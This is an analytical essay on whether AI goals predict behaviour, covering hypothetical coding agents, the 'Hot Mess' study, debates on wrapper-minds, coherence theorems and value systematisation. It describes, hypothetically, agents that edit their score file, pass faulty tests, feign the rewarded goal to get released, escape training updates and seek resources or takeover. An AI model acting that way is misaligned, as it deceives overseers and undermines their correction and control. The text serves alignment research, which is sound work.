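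An open door is weak evidence that a robot has a single goal, since a robot with many motives may not look far enough ahead to lock it. A locked door is better evidence of many motives, although a robot that keeps locking doors against itself might eventually merge those motives into one goal. A sceptic could still explain the locked door by adding a clause to the single goal that values locked doors, but a goal that gains a clause after every surprise only describes what the robot has already done and doesn't help predict what it will do next.

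## Does motivation determine behaviour in new situations?

Researchers care about an AI's goals mainly because they want to predict what it will do where nobody has yet watched it. The case for studying goals starts from an argument about mechanisms in general:

1. In every situation, a system's behaviour comes from its internal mechanisms working on what it observes.
2. Different mechanisms can behave identically in all the training situations and differently elsewhere.
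3. The training record therefore fits several mechanisms, and a prediction about a new situation needs some further information about which one the system has.

For a neural network, the first premise is almost trivially true, since the weights and the input together determine the probability of every action. The corridor robots illustrated the second premise, and the number of policies that fit a record grows exponentially with the number of untested situations. The further information that the conclusion calls for may be about what training tends to produce, so it need not come from looking inside the system.

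This argument does not involve motivation, and it applies just as well to the lever policy, which consists of two numbers and has no motives. Even complete information about a mechanism may not help much in predicting what it will do. Developers have every weight of their models, but they can't tell by inspecting the weights what a model will do next week. They can run the model in a mock-up of the new situation, but only if they have thought of that situation, and the result is misleading if the model acts differently in mock-ups.

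A motivation is supposed to be a description of a system's mechanism that is short enough to use. This works only if something in the mechanism functions as an aim, so that the system adapts its actions to the circumstances to serve that aim. Suppose an agent finds a door locked and looks for a key, then finds no key and phones a locksmith. "It wants to get in" explains both actions and suggests that the agent would also try a window. No such phrase describes the lever policy better than "it pulls left". Moving from mechanism to motivation therefore assumes that the system has an aim, an empirical claim that could be true of some systems and false of others.

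### Four coding agents

Suppose a company trains four agents to write functions from specifications. The reward is the share of automated tests each function passes. In training, the tests always match the specification, the agents can't change the file that stores the score, and every task counts. All four write the same correct code.

One agent wants software that works, and another wants reward. The third is a schemer, whose long-term goal has nothing to do with software. The fourth has only habits tied to contexts, such as following a specification when it reads one and changing the code when a test fails.

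Each of three new situations changes one thing. In the first, delivery is free under the specification for orders of €50 or more, but a faulty test passes only if an order of exactly €50 is charged for delivery. In the second, the agent can edit the score that the training program will read, and knows that nobody would notice. In the third, the agent is convinced that nothing it does will be scored.

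| Motivation | The test is wrong | The score can be edited | It believes nothing is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants working software | Makes delivery free at €50 and fails the test | Leaves the score alone | Writes the same code as before |
| Wants reward | Charges at €50 and passes the test | Edits the score | *Open:* no action brings reward, so habit or a weaker motive decides |
| Wants something unrelated in the long term | *Open:* does whatever it thinks makes its release more likely | *Open:* depends on whether a higher score would help its goal | *Open:* may keep working or turn to its own project, depending on the goal and on who is watching |
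| Has habits tied to contexts | *Open:* depends on whether the specification or the failing test has the stronger pull | *Open:* no habit formed around an editable score | Writes the same code, if the specification still triggers the habit |

In six of the twelve cells, we can't predict what the agent will do from its motivation alone. This is true of the schemer's whole row, because its long-term goal explains why it acts, but we can't tell from the goal alone which act would serve it. If we also know that the schemer expects the company to release whichever model scores highest, we can predict that it will pass the faulty test. To predict what the agent with habits will do, we would need to know how strong each habit is.

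### Beliefs, perception and ability

Even in the settled cells, behaviour depends on more than motivation. The agent that wants working software would write a function that charges for delivery at €50 if it thought the test was right and the specification had a misprint, if it didn't notice the conflict, or if it couldn't write the function any other way.

The reward-optimiser edits the score only because it knows that nobody would notice. Suppose instead that honest work would earn a reward of 0.8, an undetected edit 1, and a detected edit 0. If it thinks the chance of detection is 10%, editing has an expected reward of 0.9, so it edits. If it thinks the chance is 30%, the expected reward falls to 0.7, and the same motivation leads it to do the honest work.

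Philosophers used this point against behaviourism, the view that to want something is just to be disposed to behave in certain ways. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block recounts an argument by Chisholm and Geach that what a desire leads someone to do depends on the rest of their mind. For example, someone who wants an ice cream cone will take one they are offered only if they recognise it as a cone, don't suspect a joke involving axle grease, and don't have a stronger wish to avoid owing a favour.

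*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. People can usually guess an animal's desires, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, and can then infer its beliefs from what it does. With language models, both beliefs and desires are uncertain, so the same actions fit many combinations of the two. If a model that only produces text contradicts itself, there may be no separate action to show which statement it believes. With coding agents, observers have at least some actions to compare with the text.

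Researchers can sometimes check beliefs separately. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that its model had a coarse internal map of the grid, which showed roughly where the agent and the goal were, and that the agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map.

So motivation alone does not determine how an agent behaves in a new situation. But if two agents see, believe and can do the same things, a difference in motivation can still make them act differently, as it did at the uncovered bin. A difference in beliefs can do the same when their motivation is identical. One reason to worry more about motivation is that better agents tend to have more accurate beliefs, which pushes their beliefs towards agreement, while nothing so obvious pushes their goals towards agreement.

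### What structure predicts without content

cfoster0's version of the argument was about motivational structure, but learning that a coding agent is a wrapper-mind wouldn't tell us whether it will edit the score file. Structure does affect how far one observation about content carries. Suppose an agent faces ten new situations, and in each it will either serve its users or serve itself. If we know that a single goal governs all ten and that the goal is one of two candidates, a single test that separates the candidates settles every situation. If the agent instead has ten unrelated motives, one for each situation, the same test settles one situation and leaves $2^9 = 512$ possible combinations for the other nine. Someone who tested the agent once and didn't know its structure couldn't tell whether they had learned almost everything or almost nothing.

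### Are motives only summaries of behaviour?

Perhaps "it wants reward" just means "it would edit the score, it would pass the faulty test, and so on". In that case the motive can't explain the behaviour, and we would have to know the behaviour before we could know the motive.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account along these lines in *True Believers* (1981). People can predict a system from its physics or from its design, as they do when they expect an alarm clock to ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. They can also take what Dennett calls the intentional stance. This means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predicting that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, any system people can reliably predict this way, across a wide range of behaviour, really does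 have beliefs and desires.

We can attribute beliefs and desires to anything in a way that fits its behaviour. For example, we could explain why a lectern stays put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. Dennett excluded the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so attributing them adds no predictive power. Attributing a goal to an AI has the same defect if we add a clause to the goal every time the AI surprises us.

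Dennett argued that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern when it adds predictive power. In his example, Mrs Gardner answers the phone and tells the caller to pick up some wine on the way home, since the boss is coming to dinner. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. Martians who calculated the path of every particle could predict this too, but they would need vastly more information, including why the car slowed down at a junction five miles away. A motive in Dennett's sense supports predictions about cases nobody has seen, even if it is not a separate part of the machine.

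Dennett's view also distinguishes the four coding agents, because they have different dispositions. They would act differently if the score were editable, even if nobody ever makes it so. But these dispositions are hard to identify. Dennett's rule is to assume that an agent believes the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests, so a forecaster first needs some idea of what the agent wants. For people, Dennett could start from a standard list of desires that includes survival, food and comfort. He accepted that two rival interpretations might fit a person about equally well, but thought this negligible in practice for beings as complex as humans, which we can't assume for an AI that we know only from its training record.

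Block argued that a system's behavioural dispositions don't settle whether it is intelligent. He imagined programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are sensible. A machine stores the list. Each time a person types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would respond sensibly to anything anyone typed, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence in its replies was the programmers'.

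Such a machine could not be built in practice. Block roughly estimated that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences, so a 100-sentence conversation could be any of $10^{1500}$ strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was targeting a claim about what intelligence means. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends such tests against this argument and cites a paper whose title denies that any memorising machine could pass the Turing test. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects instead that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner process.

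We can adapt Block's machine to motives by building a table that stores what the agent that wants working software would do in every possible task of up to an hour. Dennett's criterion seems to imply that this table wants working software, while Block's reasoning suggests that it wants nothing. The dispute doesn't affect predictions for the first hour, because the table and the agent would act identically. After that, the agent would carry on, but the table would have no entry to follow. A smaller table that covered only the training tasks would have no entry for the first new task.

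For forecasting, whether a motive is "really" there matters less than whether the mechanism behind the behaviour also works in new cases. Dennett thought that the brain must use a compact, extendable system of representation because it copes with too many situations to store as anything like a list. The same reasoning suggests that a network which handles many unfamiliar tasks isn't merely looking them up, though parts of it may be. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein therefore examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends that people ask how far it makes sense to treat an AI as an agent, given what they know about it, instead of arguing about whether it is one.

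### Errors that serve no goal

An AI's behaviour in a new situation might also be a muddle. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of what models get wrong is consistent and how much varies from one attempt to the next. They split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error. If a model's code fails a test in all 30 attempts, the error is 1, all of it bias, and the incoherence is 0. If the code fails in 3 of 30 attempts, the error is 0.1, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so the incoherence is 90%.

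The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, running each question at least 30 times. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, 500 software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. On one disconnection question, which the team picked for its unusually high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt.

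In all these settings, errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were clearly more incoherent in the longer half of these attempts than in the shorter half, though accuracy was similar. Model size had no consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and tended to make less coherent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent can't average irreversible actions, such as deleting a database.

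The team also trained small networks, from 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They still worry about goals that developers train in by mistake.

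In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM argued that the experiment with small networks confuses inability with propensity. A small network that consistently misses the target in the same direction has high bias, but it isn't necessarily pursuing a different goal. RobertM also objected that the incoherence measure ignores the size of the error, so a model whose tiny error is nearly all variance counts as extremely incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent.

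Sohl-Dickstein, one of the team, replied that a model with mostly random errors would still be better, because any unintended goal it pursued would vary across runs and over time. He agreed that parts of the blog post about the study were sloppy, and the team revised it to clarify that the measure covers only the share of variance in the errors. Another member conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing word for it.

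*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that models' answers scatter more when their reasoning is longer. A long chain of plausible steps can justify more of the possible answers than a short one, so the scatter might come from the questions rather than the models. The correlation would still hold, but any conclusion drawn from it about how AI minds work would be weaker.

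The study is evidence against the idea that every mistake reveals a hidden aim, but it is much weaker evidence about the coding agents in the table. Measuring bias and variance requires a known right answer, and a schemer that answers correctly throughout testing adds to neither. The study's models also date from mid-2025 and are well behind current ones.

Variance also doesn't show that an agent has no motives. In some games the best strategy is to randomise, as a commenter on RobertM's post pointed out, so a perfect player would vary its moves. The coding agent with habits might follow the specification in 40% of its attempts at the €50 task and satisfy the faulty test in the other 60%. If following the specification is the right answer, 40% of its error is variance, even though the strengths of its two habits determine the odds exactly. A forecaster who knew everything about those habits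 could still give only the odds for any single attempt.

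## Must an agent end up with one fixed goal?

Someone who knew everything about the coding agent's two habits could still give only the odds of what it would do. An agent with one fixed goal would be easier to predict, and some people who work on alignment expect capable agents to end up that way whatever they start with. Some argue that training forces a single goal on an agent, and others argue that an agent with several goals would combine them into one itself.

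### Ruthenis's argument from training

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* starts from how methods such as gradient descent work. They change an agent a little at a time, always in a direction that improves its score, and on average the changes shrink as the agent improves. Ruthenis concludes that training is in effect a search for a mind that needs no further correction.

Ruthenis granted that such a mind need not plan everything from a single goal. A calculator does arithmetic perfectly without having a goal, and in many environments quick rules of thumb work as well as planning and take less computation. In more complex environments, several contextual goals might add up to a good proxy for the rewarded one. But if training moves the agent among many very different environments, some of them new to it, any given proxy will favour different actions from the rewarded goal in at least one of them.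 The agent will then lose reward, and training will correct it. Ruthenis argued that the agent can therefore do well everywhere only by representing the rewarded goal explicitly and pursuing it.

So far, the agent could still have other goals. Ruthenis argued that scarcity would remove them. Suppose a racing boat likes to turn circles, each of which burns 10 litres of fuel, and the race itself takes 90. With 150 litres, the boat can turn a circle and still win, so a reward for winning does not discourage circling. With 95 litres, a boat that turns even one circle runs out of fuel before the finish. If training includes enough races like this, it will remove the habit. The boat will also learn, for the same reason, to take every chance to get more fuel. Ruthenis expected this process to produce an agent that gathers resources for the rewarded goal and sacrifices everything else to it.

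Ruthenis did not expect real training to turn agents fully into wrapper-minds, only to move them in that direction, and accepted that some might stop halfway, as humans have. Ruthenis later explained that "the rewarded goal" meant the natural goal that the rewards imply, such as finding the cheese in a maze, not the reward signal itself. So the argument gives reason to expect wrapper-minds but not reward-optimisers.

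### Other ways to avoid correction

cfoster0 replied that an agent can avoid updates without pursuing the rewarded goal. It can stop exploring, systematically avoid rewards, or break out of training altogether.

The policy-gradient formula supports this. Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left path brings a reward of 10 and the right path a reward of 1. If it goes left with probability $p$, then at a step size of 1 the average update raises its score for going left by

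$$p\,(1-p)\,(10-1)$$

This is 2.25 when $p$ is 50%, and about 0.09 when $p$ is either 99% or 1%. So the updates shrink by the same amount for an agent that nearly always gets the large reward as for one that hardly ever does.

cfoster0 described how an agent could end up in the second position. It has some bad luck on the left path early in training, so it learns to expect little there. When it later goes left by accident, it turns back before reaching the reward. Even if it always completed the path, an agent that went left once in 10,000 times would get an average update of only 0.0009, and training might end long before such updates changed its behaviour.

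Another of cfoster0's examples was CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Early in training, the boat happens to turn a circle in a lagoon and scores points, which strengthens its tendency to circle. A boat that keeps circling rarely reaches the finish line, so training has few chances to strengthen finishing. Ruthenis noted that the actual game rewarded hitting objects, not winning. The boat was therefore doing what the reward favoured, which makes the game a better example of a habit that reinforces itself than of an agent that departs from the rewarded goal.

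The example of MuZero, a program that plans its moves using a learned model, avoids this problem. Suppose someone further trains a version that already plays chess well, giving it a reward of 1 for sending its king unprotected towards the enemy pawns and 0 for anything else. The program has learned to avoid the moves that lead there. If getting there takes five such moves in a row, and the program makes each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, it will succeed about once in $10^{15}$ attempts. Until then it has no reward to learn from, so it can go on protecting its king indefinitely.

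Ruthenis answered that training capable of producing general intelligence would need a lot of exploration, because the agent would have to discover strategies as unusual as inventing technology. Such an agent would usually find the better-rewarded options too. This is a good reply to the MuZero example, but Ruthenis's argument works only if the agent tries nearly everything that would expose a wrong goal. cfoster0 pointed out that a smart agent in the real world has to be selective, since most ways of exploring are useless or disastrous.

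An agent that influences its own training data can also improve its score without changing its goals. cfoster0 compared this to an image generator trained to produce pictures that a second network classifies as real. Suppose the generator draws dogs, cats and horses equally often, and 90% of its dogs pass as real but only 30% of its cats and horses do. Its overall success rate is 50%. If it starts drawing only dogs, which engineers call mode collapse, the rate rises to 90%, although it has not become any better at drawing. Similarly, an agent can get more reward by staying in situations where pursuing its existing goals is already rewarded. Varied environments prevent this only if the trainers, not the agent, control which situations it encounters.

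### Does variety leave only one goal?

Even perfect exploration might not determine what an agent wants. cfoster0 imagined a wrapper-mind with some unrelated goal that works out what its trainers reward and does it for as long as that serves its own goal. It scores as well as an agent that wants the rewarded goal for its own sake, so selection for high scores can't favour one over the other. The wrapper-mind would drop the rewarded goal as soon as pretending stopped being useful, though Ruthenis thought such an agent had essentially become a pursuer of that goal.

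More varied environments might not help either. The agent may learn what its trainers reward without coming to want it, as cfoster0 had argued about training that covers every situation.

Turner also argued that even if no training scenario would change an agent that wants the rewarded goal, training won't necessarily produce one. An agent whose contextual motives lead it to choose the best action in every training scenario would also receive no updates. Ruthenis replied that if these motives always serve the rewarded goal, the agent acts just like a wrapper-mind. If they sometimes don't, Ruthenis argued, the agent scores worse and training will improve it, provided that a series of small changes leads in the right direction. The first part of this reply covers only situations like those in training, and the second depends on a series of changes that nobody has shown to exist.

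Scarce fuel doesn't guarantee that training will remove the circling habit either. The boat could learn to turn circles only when it has plenty of fuel. It would then win every race, so a reward for winning would leave the habit unchanged. To remove it, the reward would have to fall with every wasted second or litre. Even then, if circling lowered the reward only slightly, training might take a very long time to remove the habit.

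cfoster0 also suspected the argument of being circular. Whenever somebody describes an agent that training leaves with the wrong goal, a defender can say that the environments were not varied enough or the selection not strong enough. The claim then becomes that training produces an agent with the rewarded goal if it selects hard enough to produce one. The objection would lose its force if someone could say in advance how much variety is enough. Even then, the answer might be of little practical use. If it took a trillion episodes to remove every proxy, cfoster0 noted, a smart agent could settle on one in the first million and then find a way to stop training from changing it.

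### A generator of new heuristics

Ruthenis then revised the argument to define "varied enough" more precisely. The environment must be too complex for the agent to store rules of thumb, or heuristics, for all of it. The agent then has to make up new heuristics as it goes, so it needs a mechanism for generating them. Ruthenis regarded having such a mechanism as more or less the same thing as general intelligence.

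Suppose a boat's races vary so much that it sometimes races in space, and sometimes wins by designing the fastest boat or training the best pilot. When it uses its generator to find ways of winning, it gets reward, which strengthens both the generator and the tendency to use it for winning. It gets no extra reward for using the generator to find more beautiful ways of turning circles. Ruthenis argued that after many episodes, the agent will have a powerful generator that it uses only to win.

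Ruthenis added that the agent's goal would have to get closer to the rewarded one as the generator improved. An agent with a weak generator loses little reward by pursuing a slightly wrong goal, but one with a powerful generator can pursue that goal to an extreme that no longer brings reward. Either the agent's goal improves along with its abilities, or its abilities stop growing. Ruthenis made an exception for an agent that understands its training well enough to pretend to have the rewarded goal, since its abilities could keep growing while its actual goal stayed the same.

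cfoster0 accepted that a capable agent needs a generator, but thought it could be a general tool that works for any subgoal. Once an agent has worked out that it needs a fast boat, thinking about victory won't help it shape the hull. In very varied environments it will need help with subgoals of every kind, which makes the generator better at all of them. A set of contextual motives could then call on the generator as easily as a single goal could. Ruthenis had no objection to a general tool, as long as the agent used it for subgoals that it had chosen because they would help it win.

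cfoster0 also found a gap in the logic. Suppose a generator does improve faster when the agent wants the rewarded goal for its own sake. This doesn't show that the generator can't become good enough for general intelligence in an agent that wants something else. Runners may get fitter sooner if they train at high altitude, but it doesn't follow that everyone who finishes a marathon has trained there.

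Much of the remaining dispute was about whether an agent could get better at something it valued but its training ignored. Ruthenis imagined a boat that likes making artful circles but is rewarded only at the end of each race, for winning. Good and bad circles receive the same reinforcement, so the boat never gets better at making them. Since shorter circles help it win sooner, its circles shrink until they disappear. cfoster0 suggested that a boat with a memory could practise within a race, so that its last circles were better than its first. If training gave more credit to actions shortly before the reward, it would reinforce the later, better circles more. Ruthenis doubted that practice within a race could keep up with selection across many races, which would improve only the boat's racing.

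cfoster0 then questioned whether anyone could produce general intelligence with rewards at the end of an episode as the only source of learning. Such an agent would learn nothing from its mistakes or from reaching a subgoal unless it also happened to succeed. Many reinforcement learning methods instead use the agent's own predictions. In temporal-difference learning, the agent keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the reward to come from each situation $s$. When it moves to a new situation $s'$ and receives reward $r$, it learns from the error

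$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Suppose the boat's estimate of its total reward is 2, then rises to 5 when it reaches a shortcut. With no immediate reward and no discounting, the prediction error is 3, so the move that led to the shortcut gets credit before the race is over. What the agent has already learned thus affects what it learns next. This gives it some influence over its own development, though less than one might conclude from cfoster0's argument, because the estimates are themselves corrected when they mispredict reward.

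By this point, cfoster0 thought that Ruthenis was defending a narrower claim than at the start, one about behaviour in training rather than structure. In this version, an agent might stop improving instead of coming to share the rewarded goal, and the claim applied only where reward at the end of an episode was the sole source of updates. cfoster0 remained somewhat sceptical of it but did not disagree much. Ruthenis admitted to not having considered other kinds of training when writing the essay, but still held that only certain internal structures could produce the behaviour in question. cfoster0 replied that an agent with a very different structure could have the same abilities, so the argument also needed a premise about inductive bias. They did not resolve this disagreement.

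Ruthenis gave a good reason to expect varied training to favour broad motives over narrow proxies, at least in agents that explore widely. But a wrapper-mind's goal must also be one that nothing inside the agent can revise. Training can penalise an agent for changing its goal mid-episode if the change lowers its reward, but not for changing it years after training ends.

### Alice and the werewolf

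An agent might also unify its goals without any pressure from training. Rob Bensinger argued this when nostalgebraist asked where fixed goals would come from. He compared an agent whose goals change over time to a group of agents competing for the same resources. In his example, Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants very different things. Human-Alice would like to chain up the werewolf or find a cure, and the werewolf would like to stop her.

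We can put numbers on their choices:

| What happens at full moon | Value to human-Alice | Value to werewolf-Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf is in chains | 10 | 0 |
| Werewolf roams the village | 0 | 10 |
| Werewolf roams a fenced forest | 7 | 7 |

Suppose they fight over whether to use the chains. If each has an even chance of winning and spends effort worth 2, each can expect 5 − 2 = 3. Both would do better by agreeing on the forest. Bensinger suggested that they might even turn themselves into a single agent that maximises a compromise between their goals, such as

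$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}\,U_{\text{human}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,U_{\text{werewolf}}$$

The forest scores 7 on this measure, and the other two options score 5. Both versions of Alice would like her to have stable goals, though each would prefer those goals to be its own.

Pope doubted that trained systems start out with a single goal, but he expected some unification. He thought that if the parts of a mind were rational enough, they would negotiate until the whole acted as though it had a utility function.

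The compromise will last only if it binds both sides. Human-Alice is in charge for most of the month and could chain up the werewolf despite their agreement. Bensinger also considered this kind of outcome, in which the strongest of several competing agents may take over. But both routes to a single goal require an agent that can foresee its own changes and act on them. The conflict must also do the agent enough harm to be worth ending. The cleaning robot's litter and charging motives rarely conflict, so it would gain little from merging them.

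A merged goal might also have little to do with what training rewarded, since it would depend on which motives the agent had when it merged them and how strong each one was.

### Money pumps and coherence theorems

Inconsistent goals can also cost an agent money. Suppose Alice prefers a theatre ticket to a steak dinner as a human, but prefers the steak as a werewolf. A dealer charges €1 to swap the ticket for the steak at full moon and €1 to swap it back the next morning. After 12 full moons, Alice has the ticket she started with and is €24 poorer. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump.

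An agent can fall for a money pump even if its preferences never change. Suppose it always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a penny to swap anything for something it prefers. If it starts with C, it will swap it for B, then A, then C again, ending up with what it had at the start and three pennies less.

Many writers on AI risk have used such cases to argue that advanced agents will maximise expected utility. They cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any other agent is liable to choose a strategy that leaves it worse off in some respect and better off in none, and they expect advanced agents to avoid such strategies. Even if this argument were right, it would not show that these agents have fixed goals, since an agent's utility function can change over time.

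The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the premise about theorems in *There are no coherence theorems*. The best-known candidate is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which holds that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
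- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

The theorem doesn't concern losing money. Thornley finds similar gaps in the other candidates. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that leave an agent worse off, but it assumes Completeness and Transitivity.

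Completeness matters most here, because an agent with several motives may have no common scale on which to compare them. Thornley distinguishes being unable to compare two options from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

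Suppose this person has the egg and the dollar. A dealer offers to swap both for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg alone. The person has no preference against either swap, but would be a dollar poorer after accepting both. The person can avoid this loss by following a policy Thornley proposes, which is never to choose anything worse than an option already turned down. The person would then refuse the egg alone, having already given up the egg and the dollar together, and keep the album.

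Thornley proves that this policy protects an agent against every money pump for Completeness and never requires it to act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and that it can predict its own later choices. One commenter proposed restoring the theorem simply by swapping any two goods between which the agent has no preference, in whichever direction completes the pump. The commenter expected the agent not to object, but an agent with Thornley's policy would object.

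In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson defends the four axioms as requirements of rationality and claims to have compelling money pumps for all except Continuity. Thornley replies that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume the fourth, Completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with preferential gaps. Even if rationality does require the axioms, it doesn't follow that advanced AIs will satisfy them.

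An agent that follows Thornley's policy can keep several goals without putting them on a common scale and still avoid sure losses, so the threat of money pumps doesn't force an agent to merge its motives. Real agents may not adopt the policy, though, and one that followed it for a long time might come to look more like an agent with complete preferences, because each option it turned down would limit what it could accept later. cfoster0 similarly argued to Ruthenis that an agent which endorses many overlapping goals, and has no complete ranking of outcomes, would have little reason to turn itself into a wrapper-mind.

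### How values could become more systematic

An agent could also move towards a single goal because it finds a simpler way to understand what it already values. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent can learn to represent its values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Physicists did something similar with their beliefs when they came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

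Ngo's clearest example in humans is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions. They must also accept some conclusions that most people find repugnant. Ngo describes this as a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, by which he means keeping the values one already has. How people make this trade-off varies by person and by area. They rarely feel a need to systematise their taste in food, for example.

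An AI that valued curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might systematise these values into the goal of gaining power over the world. One that valued obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted in an idealised setting. Ngo thinks systematisation is the most plausible way for AIs to acquire broad goals that would lead them to take over, though the second example shows that the results can also be good.

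Training could cause systematisation directly, because gradient descent tends to find simple solutions and developers often strengthen this tendency. An AI could also work out how to trade off its goals in a new situation, and later training could build its conclusions into its weights. Systematisation might not begin until the AI meets something unfamiliar. Ngo compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. In that case, even a perfect method for reading an AI's goals during training would miss the goal that later mattered, because the AI would not have it yet.

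Ngo doubts that systematisation would usually go far enough to produce a paperclip maximiser. An AI with ordinary values would find a universe of paperclips as unappealing as people do, so it would have a reason to stop before its values changed that much. Ngo expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative than humans, because large networks have more room for complicated values. The simplest values also need not be about tiny physical objects. For a mind that already has concepts such as intelligence, power and human flourishing, maximising one of these might be about as simple as maximising molecules of a certain shape.

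Wanting reward isn't a natural end point either, because reward is a simple concept during training but poorly defined afterwards. Ngo therefore expects further systematisation to push an AI towards values that apply in more situations. Christiano suggested that an AI might care about reward only if its episode becomes training data. Ngo answers that this condition has many unclear cases, such as an episode that developers use to train some versions of a model but not others.

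Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls concretisation. Suppose an AI values acquiring resources, and developers then train it in environments where money is the only resource. Valuing money would earn just as much reward, and if that value is simpler, the broader one might disappear. Concretisation could turn a schemer into an honest agent if the schemer's hidden goal rarely affected its actions and wanting to behave well was simpler. But concretisation could also help produce a single goal. If an AI merged nine of its ten values into one, the tenth would account for much of the remaining complexity, and training might remove it.

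One commenter asked why conflicts between values need fixing, since people often follow whichever value feels stronger at the time. Another pointed out that broad plans can serve narrow values. An AI that loved only two people might try to improve the economy for their sake without coming to care about anyone else. Its behaviour might look like systematisation, but it would still sacrifice the economy if that were better for those two people.

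Ngo's account also leaves open whether the resulting values would be fixed. An agent that has replaced its old values with simpler ones could replace those too. It becomes a wrapper-mind only if it stops revising its values and nothing inside it can restart the revision.

### Building a wrapper-mind, or thinking one's way to it

Nesov thought that AIs without a fixed goal might build an agent with one to make the best use of the universe's resources, as people might. This wrapper-mind would pursue its builders' values, which would match human values only by an unlikely coincidence.

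Turner's doubts about whether wrapper-minds are best at achieving goals apply here too. An AI with many motives would also face the problem people face now of having to express everything it cared about in a goal that nobody could later correct. It might reasonably decide not to try. But if many AIs were able to create a wrapper-mind, it might take only one less cautious AI for that to happen.

Avoiding wrapper-minds would still leave some of the dangers associated with them. As another commenter told nostalgebraist, a mind that keeps changing its goals will still tend to seek things that are useful for most goals, such as resources. An AI that wanted to cure diseases this year and explore space the next could find control of the power grid useful for both goals.

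How an AI's goals develop may depend less on training than on what the AI concludes when it thinks about them. Mallen's behavioral selection model predicts an AI's motivations from which patterns of thought training selects. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen concedes that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. A commenter on the original essay, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, had pointed out the same omission and expected reflection to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs.

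Mallen compares AIs to people, who get many of their motives from culture rather than directly from the selection that shaped their ancestors. Mallen expects AI motivations to change in a similar way during deployment, especially if AIs gain better memory, communicate with other copies of themselves and control their own learning.

Reflection need not lead to a single goal. People can think about why they get thirsty without becoming less thirsty. But if reflection does turn out to matter most, even a correct theory of what training selects would predict only the motives an AI has when it begins to reflect.

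## What favours one motivation when training scores are equal

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts which motives training selects by considering what an agent with each candidate motive would do in training, and how much those actions would help that motive end up in the model people use. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a rewarded action, so a motive gains influence if the behaviour it causes earns reward.

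Suppose a coding agent gets a point for each of ten tests it passes, and up to one more from a second model that grades the code's style. One of the tests is wrong, so an agent that only wants working software fails it and gets at most 10 points. A reward-optimiser can get all 11, and so can a schemer that expects a high score to lead to its release. An agent with a patchwork of proxies can too, because it likes tests to pass and code to look elegant, and it need not think about points. All three high scorers take the same actions, so the reward cannot favour one over another.

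In Mallen's chain from actions to deployment, the patchwork aims at the causes of reward, the reward-optimiser at reward itself, and the schemer at something that comes after deployment. An agent that wants influence in deployment for its own sake can also match their training scores.

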